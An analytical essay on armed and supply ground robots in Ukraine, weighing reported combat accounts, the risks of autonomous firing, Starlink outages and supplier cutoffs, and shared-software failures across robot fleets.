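The 45-day defence of a position in 2025 was also less continuous than it sounds. In Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026), a spokesperson for the 3rd Army Corps claimed that a single Droid TW stopped every attempted breakthrough at an important intersection. Aerial drones spotted the Russians, someone confirmed the threat, and an operator about ten kilometres away fired.

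NC13's commander, Mykola Zinkevych, said the robot went back for servicing every two days, at first for four hours and later for two, according to Charter 97's *The AFU Combat Robot Held Its Own Position For 45 Days* (2026). That would have kept it out of action for 4 to 8 percent of the time. But Defence Leaders' *Ukrainian Combat Robot Holds Frontline Position for Six Weeks* also quotes him as saying that it withdrew to cover every evening, in which case it was away from the crossroads for much of the operation.

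The date of the defence is also uncertain. The corps spokesperson placed it in the summer of 2025, but Charter 97 reports that NC13 was not set up until that September. Ukrainian News' *AFU ground drone with machine gun holds position* dates the corps' announcement to 22 December, so autumn seems more likely. These accounts all rely on the unit or the manufacturer. They are good evidence that a robot can help close a crossroads for weeks, but weaker evidence that nothing got past it.

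In the action near Dobropillia that Noone describes, armed robots fought on the Ukrainian side of the front. The five Russians who died there had slipped through the lines and hidden in small buildings north of the town. It is harder to identify enemies there, because a figure in a doorway could be a Ukrainian soldier or a resident. In July 2026 Ukrainian forces dropped an ARK-1 robot with a machine gun onto the Kinburn Spit, a strip of occupied land south of Mykolaiv, but the outcome is unclear.

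The details of the attack by 28 robots near Lyman in November 2026 come mainly from Russian Telegram channels. Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* repeats their count of two robots with automatic grenade launchers, 18 with a pair of AT4 anti-tank weapons each and eight with explosives. An AT4 fires only once, so those 18 robots had 36 shots in total. Russian sources say FPV drones and air-dropped munitions stopped the attack. 24 Канал calls it the first assault in history with robots alone, but Khartiia had claimed that distinction nearly two years earlier. No Ukrainian infantry took part, so Ukraine probably lost only machines in the failed attack.

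No published account describes an armed ground robot in Ukraine shooting its own side, driving off out of control or killing a civilian by mistake. This is only mildly reassuring, because units publish their successes and armed missions are still rare. If Ukrainian units carried out 50 a month for a year and reported every accident, 600 missions without one would still be compatible with a true rate of one accident per 200 missions. "Happy", the commander of Khartiia's ground-robot platoon, told the newsletter The Counteroffensive, in an article republished by The Kyiv Independent, that he expects someone to eventually make a serious mistake with artificial intelligence in drones.

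### How much damage before someone can stop it

Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, measures the danger of such a mistake by a weapon's damage potential, the harm it could do before a person can correct it. It depends on five things:

- the hazard of the task and the place
- the time from failure to correction
- the speed at which the weapon attacks
- the ammunition it carries
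- the area it can reach

A rough formula combines the first four:

D = h × min(M, vt)

Here, h is the average harm per shot, M is the ammunition, v is the rate of fire, and t is the time to correction. Reach determines who could be a victim.

Suppose a Droid TW with 480 rounds fires without approval at the wrong people. At 500 rounds a minute, it fires about 83 rounds if an operator stops it after ten seconds. If jamming has cut the link, it can fire all 480 in just under a minute of continuous fire. Losing the link could therefore let it fire up to about six times as many rounds, but a longer outage wouldn't increase that number because the gun would be empty.

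Time matters more if people come into view slowly. A robot that waits in one place for three days without contact could fire a few rounds at each group that passes, including soldiers coming to repair it. If it stays parked and has an effective range of one kilometre, the danger is mostly within a circle of 3.1 square kilometres, though stray bullets fly farther. A unit that knows where the robot is can keep people out of that area, as it would with a marked minefield.

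Driving makes this much harder. The developer gives the Droid TW an operating radius of up to 24 kilometres, according to Charter 97. If it drove that far in a straight line while free to fire, it would bring about 51 square kilometres within range of its gun. Locking the gun when the link is lost removes almost all of the hazard. If designers won't do that, having the robot stop driving at least keeps the dangerous area small and its location known.

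A long-range loitering munition has the opposite profile. Israel's Harpy circles over an area, looks for radars and dives into one it detects. The figures below for the munition are assumptions, not the Harpy's specifications.

| Factor | Gun robot parked without a link | Loitering munition without a link |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Bullets aimed at people | One warhead aimed at a radar |
| Time to correction | Up to three days | Two hours, until the flight ends |
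| Speed of attack | 500 rounds a minute | One attack |
| Ammunition | 480 rounds | One warhead |
| Reach | 3.1 square kilometres | Nearly 16,000 square kilometres |

The estimate of the munition's reach assumes a speed of 180 km/h and a sensor that detects radars within 20 kilometres on either side. One munition can make at most one wrong attack, but that could be on a radar in a neighbouring country. The gun robot can kill more people, but only near where it stands. Broken ground and low speed therefore reduce a gun robot's damage potential by limiting its reach, but they don't affect how fast it shoots. Scharre also adds up the damage potential of all identical weapons operating at once, since they are likely to share the same software flaw.

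### Does machine driving lead to machine firing?

Aiming software in Ukraine did not have to wait for driving software, and a designer can still install either without the other. The Droid TW could already detect and track targets in April 2025, when a person still drove it with a tablet or a gamepad. Ukrainian driving systems had their first reported combat missions more than a year later. This order of events does not support the last premise of the argument from jamming, that units which accept machine driving will come to accept machine firing.

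But this also means that letting the machine fire on its own needs little new engineering. When software already finds a person, follows him and points the gun, it lacks only permission to fire. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) warns that procurement rules assume a weapon stays the same after purchase, but a software update a week later can greatly expand what it does.

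Ukraine's rules are less clear than its officials' statements. Small Wars Journal reports that Ukraine officially fields no system that selects and attacks targets without human involvement, and that it prohibits artificial intelligence in the final stage of an interception. That prohibition is hard to reconcile with the machine guidance that some FPV drones use in their last seconds of flight. An analyst interviewed in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* had earlier found no law or formal strategy on the subject. Ukrainian units agreed that a person must be able to intervene, mainly because the software made too many mistakes.

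Requiring that an operator be able to intervene is a much weaker safeguard than requiring approval for each shot. It would allow a gun that fires unless someone stops it, and even with a perfect link, the operator may not be able to stop it before it starts shooting.

The US military's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and updated in 2023, does not ban autonomous weapons either, but it requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Small Wars Journal notes that "appropriate" remains ambiguous under jamming. Under the 2012 text, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle that lost contact was not to select and attack targets that an authorised operator had not already chosen. A gun robot built to that standard would not fire at anyone who first appeared during an outage. The directive binds only the United States, but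 others could easily copy the rule.

Statements from manufacturers and soldiers differ on whether humans must control armed robots. Poritskyi told The EurAsian Times that DevDroid's mission includes teaching turrets to kill Russian soldiers in Ukraine "without human involvement". Officials of the 3rd Army Corps told Washington Technology that a soldier must control everything that happens in war. The analyst Olena Kryzhanivska told the same publication that human control is needed because Ukrainian forces operate where children and elderly people still live.

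Aerial drones also offer a reported precedent. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), citing New Scientist, reports that ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut in 2024 with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and killed two Russian soldiers. The source, Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy, told New Scientist that the drones had no connection and sent no video, according to Tom's Hardware. Kyiv has not confirmed the test. If it happened, at least one Ukrainian team was willing to remove the need for human permission for a single mission, using aircraft that did not face the serious difficulties of driving over ground. Nothing suggests that this became routine.

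The incentives partly favour machine firing. According to Noone, full autonomy might be the answer if Russia and China find a cheap way to block Starlink. Robert Tollast, a RUSI researcher quoted in the same article, expects Ukraine to work hard on this and probably solve the problem at scale. CSIS reports that with autonomous navigation, one or two aerial drones can often do a job that used to take eight or nine. But that saving comes from navigation, which a ground robot can also do with its gun locked. Machine firing lets the robot shoot a few seconds sooner and during an outage, but it endangers the unit's own soldiers, who may walk into the robot's view at any time.

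The premise that driving software leads to automatic fire is therefore a weak prediction. Automatic fire is more likely to start with a parked turret in a place where commanders are sure that only Russians will come. Its operators might ask why they still have to approve alerts after approving hundreds of correct ones.

### Could opposing robots set each other off?

By spring 2026, observers were still waiting for a first fight between Ukrainian and Russian ground robots, according to Washington Technology. In a looser sense, machines already fight each other. According to DevDroid's account, relayed by United24 Media, a gun robot dealt with several drones and then fired on Russian infantry, and Russian artillery then shelled it. Each side's action provoked the other's, but people were involved at every stage and could have decided otherwise.

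Short warning times could remove those people from the decision to fire. A heavy machine-gun bullet covers a kilometre in under two seconds. A commander who expects enemy robots to fire automatically has a reason to allow the same, because a robot that waits for approval may be destroyed first. Small Wars Journal argues that such pressure could lead to rapid escalation driven by software, leaving no time for anyone to calm things down.

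How far one mistaken burst would spread depends on k, the average number of further bursts each burst sets off. If k is below one, a single mistake leads to an average of 1/(1 − k) bursts in total, which is two if k is 0.5 and ten if k is 0.9. If k is one or more, the shooting can continue until the robots run out of ammunition or targets.

For now k is close to zero, because neither side is known to field ground robots that return fire automatically. Distance would also keep it low. If each side spread 200 armed robots evenly along the 1,200-kilometre front, each side's robots would be six kilometres apart, well beyond the one-kilometre range of their guns. Hills and trees would block many of the remaining lines of fire. But units don't spread robots evenly, and an attack like the one near Lyman, against a line of automatic turrets, could bring dozens within range of each other.

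Even then, the guns would be empty within minutes, and an accidental firefight would change little on a front where both armies already shoot all day. The danger would be greater during a ceasefire. Both sides might leave robots in place to watch the line, since they don't get tired and are cheap to keep there. If both sides had switched on automatic fire, a deer or a patrol that took a wrong turn could start an exchange before any operator had looked at a screen. Each government would then have to work out whether the other had broken the ceasefire, possibly without video of the first shot.

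## Failures that can stop many robots at once

A firefight between automatic guns would spread because each robot reacted to another. Robots can also fail together without affecting each other, if there is a fault in the satellite network, type of circuit board or software they all depend on. Engineers call this a common-mode failure. A spare robot doesn't help if the same fault has stopped it too.

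### Two and a half hours without Starlink

At about 22:20 on 24 July 2025, Starlink failed worldwide. *Ukraine says Starlink's global outage hit its military communications* (Hunder, 2025) reports that Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, wrote at 22:41 that it was down across the entire front. Ukrainska Pravda's *Starlink back online overnight* (2025) reports that service returned between 00:35 and 01:05, so the outage lasted about 2¼ to 2¾ hours, depending on the place. A SpaceX vice-president quoted in NV's *Global Starlink failure cuts off Ukraine’s battlefield comms* (2025) blamed internal software that runs the core network. A second Starlink terminal would not have helped, because it would have used the same core network.

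Brovdi said that units carried out combat missions without a video feed and used strike drones for reconnaissance. Many of those drones send video directly to their pilots by radio, so the missing feed was probably the stream to headquarters. Another drone commander told reporters that his unit had postponed several missions, according to Polskie Radio.

Public accounts of that night describe aerial drones, not ground robots. A ground robot steered only through Starlink would have lost contact with its operator, while one with a working radio or mesh link could have kept operating. The same outage would matter more now. If each of the missions Ukraine logged in October 2026 took about five hours, roughly 200 robots were out at any moment, and an outage would strand any that had no other link.

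Starlink failed again in August 2025, and the US Navy lost contact with 24 autonomous boats off California for almost an hour, according to Jalopnik's *Global Starlink Outage Tanked U.S. Navy Drone Boat Test* (2026). On 15 September, Starlink went down along the whole Ukrainian front at about 7 am, according to Komersant Ukrainian's *Starlink fails again at the frontline* (2025). Euromaidan Press' *Frontline without internet* (2025) reports that service began to recover an hour later but was still only partly stable at 10 am.

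Such outages are a minor risk for any one robot. If three occurred in a year, each lasting one to three hours, a five-hour sortie would have about a 1 in 400 chance of overlapping with one. Drones and mines destroy robots so much more often that the effect of outages would be hard to see in a unit's loss records, even though one outage could stop robots in every brigade at once.

### When the supplier decides

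SpaceX can also cut the service on purpose. Reuters (2025) reported that Elon Musk ordered a shutdown around Kherson in September 2022, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. According to Semafor's *Musk reportedly limited Ukraine’s Starlink access during 2022 counteroffensive* (2025), surveillance drones lost their connection and artillery units that used Starlink to aim had trouble, but SpaceX disputed the Reuters report.

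The clearest effect on ground robots came on the Russian side in February 2026, when SpaceX began switching off Starlink terminals in Ukraine that were not registered with DELTA or with Diia, a civilian government portal. It also cut off any terminal moving faster than 90 km/h, to stop Russian attack drones from using Starlink (Carnegie Endowment (2026)).

Russian robots had come to depend on Starlink. StateWatch's *Російські наземні роботизовані комплекси* (2026), a Ukrainian study of Russia's ground robots, cites internal Russian army documents that list stable control through Starlink among the strengths of the most popular models. Denver7 reports that after the block, robots stopped and soldiers went in their place.

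In RBC-Ukraine's *Starlink blocked* (2026), Beskrestnov called the result a catastrophe for Russian command. Russian bloggers quoted by The Insider were less dramatic, writing that control had fallen back to the level of 2022 or early 2023 and that Russia's own satellite internet was slow and overpriced.

Ukraine's monthly count of Russian ground robots hit by its drones more than halved between January and March but had passed its January level by August, which is consistent with a serious but temporary setback for Russia. Spring mud or a change in Ukrainian drone activity could explain part of the fall. If the block caused most of it, Russia needed months to recover from a single decision by a supplier. Soldiers with six days of supplies can easily wait out an outage like the one in July 2025, but not the loss of their robots for months.

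Ukraine's Starshield accounts were exempt from the February speed limit until October 2026, when SpaceX restricted them. The new limit varied from 72 to 161 km/h, depending on the drone carrying the terminal (Safronov, *Starshield Connectivity Begins Dropping on Ukrainian Drones at Speeds Above 72 km/h*, 2026). One army corps had dropouts of 10 to 20 seconds and cancelled missions, according to *Ukraine says SpaceX limits Starlink operations, disrupting military* (The Straits Times, 2026). Service improved within days, but in November President Zelensky reported a limit of 161 km/h along the entire front (Meduza, *Zelensky says Starshield again being restricted at the front*, 2026).

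No ground robot in Ukraine drives that fast, but Safronov reports that the limits also disrupted drones used as communications relays, and a slow robot loses its link if the fast aircraft relaying its signal drops out. Stationary terminals may have been affected too. In *Starlink disruptions are being felt on the front lines of Ukraine* (Chalyi, 2026), an artilleryman in a bunker says his unit's internet slowed badly right after the announcement. If stationary terminals did slow down, ground robots may also have suffered, as they were already short of bandwidth for video.

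An operator whose video freezes can't tell whether a software fault or an order caused it. Even some specialists were unsure in October. Officials said the White House had ordered the limits, but an expert at a Ukrainian charity that supplies drones told Militarnyi he could not rule out a glitch.

The difference between a fault and a deliberate restriction matters more over the following weeks. The fault in July 2025 presumably hit both armies, since Ukrainian officials said at the time that Russian troops were also using Starlink widely. SpaceX had strong reasons to fix it quickly. A deliberate restriction can affect only one army, last as long as the supplier or its government wants, and come in the middle of an offensive. Diplomacy may end a restriction, but a link that doesn't pass through SpaceX helps in both cases.

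### How independent are six links?

Adding links helps only as far as they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of a robot's n links fails on a share p of missions, and a share β of those failures has a cause that hits all the links together. The chance of losing every link is then

P = βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

The Bizon-L has six channels. If each failed on 5 percent of missions, independently of the others, the robot would lose all six about once in 64 million missions. If one failure in ten had a shared cause, it would lose them all about once in 200 missions. Two channels would then do almost as well as six, with both lost about once in 140 missions.

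Shared causes of failure are easy to overlook. Mesh radio, an apparent alternative to Starlink, may depend on it. In the 92nd Brigade, the robot that extends the mesh network sometimes carries a Starlink terminal forward. If the mesh reaches the operator through that terminal, both links fail together. Oleksandr Dmitriev, whose OCHI system gathers video from thousands of drone crews, told Hunder that relying on cloud services for command was a "huge risk" and called for local systems that work without the internet. A brigade could find some of these dependencies by switching off Starlink during an exercise and seeing what else stops.

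### One computer in many robots

TechUnity, a Ukrainian company, says its JARVIS computer is inside ground robots from more than 25 manufacturers, according to Nexithon Technologies' *TechUnity's AetherLink GS Gives 25+ Ground-Robot Makers One Control Layer* (2026). Nexithon writes for investors and recommends this kind of product, so it has little reason to question that figure. The number of manufacturers also doesn't show how many robots carry the computer, because Tencore alone has delivered thousands of robots, while some of the 25 may have built only a few dozen.

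JARVIS combines a router, an autopilot controller and a computer in one sealed box. The operator's software switches between Starlink, mobile internet and mesh when one fails, but a router crash could cut off all three.

The version TechUnity released on 20 November 2026 can follow roads and spot FPV drones. Both functions run on the operator's laptop, so there is no central server whose failure would stop every robot. But software on the laptop presumably can't steer a robot after the link fails, when it would be most useful.

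A bad update could affect robots from many makers at once if every operator installed it on the same night. If units installed it over several weeks, the first ones to have trouble could warn the rest. Staggering the installation is delay in Perrow's sense, and it has little downside.

Russia has more reason to worry about shared parts. It keeps adapting one base robot, the Kuryer, to carry fuel, machine guns, mines and the wounded, according to Snake Island Institute's *Defense Tech Monthly* (2026). The institute also found mesh modems from a single Chinese company on five types of Russian aerial drone, and it reports predictions that ground robots will get them next. A mesh network can keep working when individual drones drop out because it sends data around them, but it would cope badly if Ukraine found a way to jam or break into that type of modem. According to StateWatch, Russia gets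 90 percent of its electronics from China, which could also decide to stop supplying them.

### Identical software can make identical mistakes

Scharre warns that a flaw in one autonomous weapon may exist in every other weapon of the same type. Large numbers could then fail at the same time and, in the worst case, attack their own side. He argues that people rarely all make the same mistake at once because their training, attention and experience differ, whereas identical programs will repeat a mistake whenever they get the same input.

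The average number of errors can hide this difference. Suppose 100 people each control an armed robot, and in a confusing situation each has an independent 1 percent chance of firing at the wrong target. On average one of them does, and the chance that ten or more do is below one in ten million. Now suppose the robots fire by themselves, and there is a 1 percent chance that the situation triggers a flaw in their shared software that makes them all fire at the wrong target. The average is still one wrong attack, but there is now a 1 percent chance of 100 wrong attacks at once.

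For a shared flaw to stop many robots at once, they must also encounter its trigger at about the same time. An oddly shaped bush confuses only the robot that sees it, but the first snow of winter, a new Russian uniform or a faulty update could affect robots along much of the front within a day or so. An enemy who discovered the flaw could also trigger it deliberately.

Requiring a person to approve each shot is a good defence against a software flaw that all the robots share. If 100 robots all marked the wrong target and each operator had a 90 percent chance of noticing, about ten would fire. The defence is weaker if the operators have all learned to trust the software. People can also share mistakes, especially if they share bad information, as the F-15 pilots over Iraq did in 1994.

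### Does variety protect the fleet?

Ukraine's robots are far more varied than Russia's. In February 2026 the defence ministry's online marketplace offered seven models from six makers, according to ArmyInform's *Ground robotic systems available for order via DOT-Chain Defence* (2026). Rivero counts hundreds of variants from dozens of firms. A bad batch of axles or a flaw in one maker's motor controller would therefore stop only part of the fleet.

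This variety leaves units with mismatched spare parts and more training to do, and it protects them only if the robots differ in the part that fails. Two machines with different tracks, motors and batteries may carry the same JARVIS board and depend on the same satellites. Mechanical faults also tend to appear in one robot at a time, as parts wear out, while a network fault can reach every robot at once.

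Ukraine would probably do better to standardise wheels, batteries and connectors, which workshops replace constantly, and to keep several kinds of radio and control software in use. The market is moving towards shared control software. TechUnity provides its control station free with robots that carry its board, and operators who learn one screen can drive many models. This helps an army short of trained people, so the army would need to preserve variety in software deliberately.

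### Ding's rival explanation

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, thinks that theories of coupling start too late in explaining accidents. In *Machine Failing*, he argues that many military software accidents originate in how armies buy software. Contractors write it to a fixed specification, and soldiers try it only near the end of development, when changes are expensive. The soldiers then get software with confusing screens, flaws that nobody who knew the work had a chance to spot, and known flaws that are too expensive to fix.

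One of his examples is the Patriot missile battery that failed to stop an Iraqi Scud missile at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in 1991. The Scud killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second, and its stored value for a tenth was too small by about a ten-millionth of a second. After 100 hours of continuous running, the accumulated error was a third of a second. A Scud travels more than 500 metres in that time, so the radar looked for it in the wrong place.

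Restarting the computer would have reset the error. Specialists knew about the flaw and had written a fix, but they did not treat it as urgent because they doubted soldiers would run the system for so long. Ding concludes that this was not one of Perrow's "normal" accidents, since people understood the cause and had a remedy.

Ding is right about why the flaw survived, but coupling helps explain why it was deadly. A Scud arrives within minutes, so the crew had no time to discover that their clock was wrong. The same error in a supply robot's clock might have caused only a wrong turn. An army can adopt both the closer contact between soldiers and programmers that Ding's account supports and the extra time and slack that Perrow's supports.

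Long running times may cause similar unexpected failures in ground robots. A developer who tests software on five-hour supply runs could miss a fault that appears on the third day of an ambush. A shared flaw also need not cause simultaneous failures. Every Patriot battery with that software had the same flaw, but the size of the resulting error depended on when its crew had last restarted the computer.

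### Workshops that change robots within hours

By Ding's reasoning, Ukraine should be good at avoiding accidents like the one at Dhahran, because its brigade workshops are close to the crews and can repair or alter a robot within hours. A workshop that heard of the Patriot's clock problem could have told crews that night to restart their computers. Ding's example of success is Kessel Run, a US Air Force software unit. He credits its repeated testing with users with reducing risks during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. One success and three accidents are limited evidence, but the argument is plausible.

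Workshops also affect common-mode failure because each brigade's changes make its robots slightly different from those of other brigades. A flaw or Russian jamming technique that stops one brigade's robots may therefore not stop another's. A workshop's mistake usually affects only its brigade's robots.

But speed leaves little time for testing. Suppose a change introduces a fault that appears once in 1,000 hours of driving. A two-hour test has a 0.2 percent chance of revealing it. A brigade with 20 robots, each driving five hours a day, would see the fault after about ten days on average. If the change went to the whole fleet, with 200 robots driving at any time, the fault would appear after about five hours. By then every robot would have it, so it is safer to try the change in one brigade first.

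Local software changes can also block repairs. A maker's fix for its standard software may not work on a robot whose software a workshop has rewritten, and the maker may not know which robots have been changed. A shared record of each robot's software version and changes would help if busy engineers kept it up to date. Workshops can do even less about faults in Starlink's core network, since they can only fit another radio before the next outage.

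### Stopping together or acting wrongly together

| Shared part | What could affect many robots at once | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite network | A software fault or a supplier's order | Robots stop or lose supervision |
| Onboard computer | A faulty update | Robots stop or drive wrongly |
| Targeting software | New weather, uniforms or deception | With automatic fire, wrong attacks |

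The public evidence shows only lost control and lost service. Starlink failures cut off drone crews and the Navy's boats, and the February block cut off Russian robots. No public report describes many ground robots in Ukraine driving off course or attacking the wrong people at the same time.

The main reason is probably that people still do most of the driving and approve the shots. StateWatch describes Russia's robots as remotely controlled, and very few of Ukraine's are truly autonomous. Remotely controlled robots generally need a person for each new action, so when many lose their operators at once, most of them stop.

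Software that drives a robot after its link fails would let robots keep moving through an outage like that of July 2025, but hundreds of them could then be relying on the same driving program at once, with nobody able to correct it. Operators also could not see that other robots were making the same wrong turn. A supply fleet could lose many machines this way, and armed robots could do far more harm if they were able to fire without an operator.

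StateWatch reports that in March 2026 a Moscow military academy patented a ground robot with a neural network that returns it to base automatically when it loses its signal. If an outage hit a whole fleet of these robots, dozens might turn back at once and block each other on the same few roads. Makers could reduce that risk by having supply robots wait different lengths of time before turning back.
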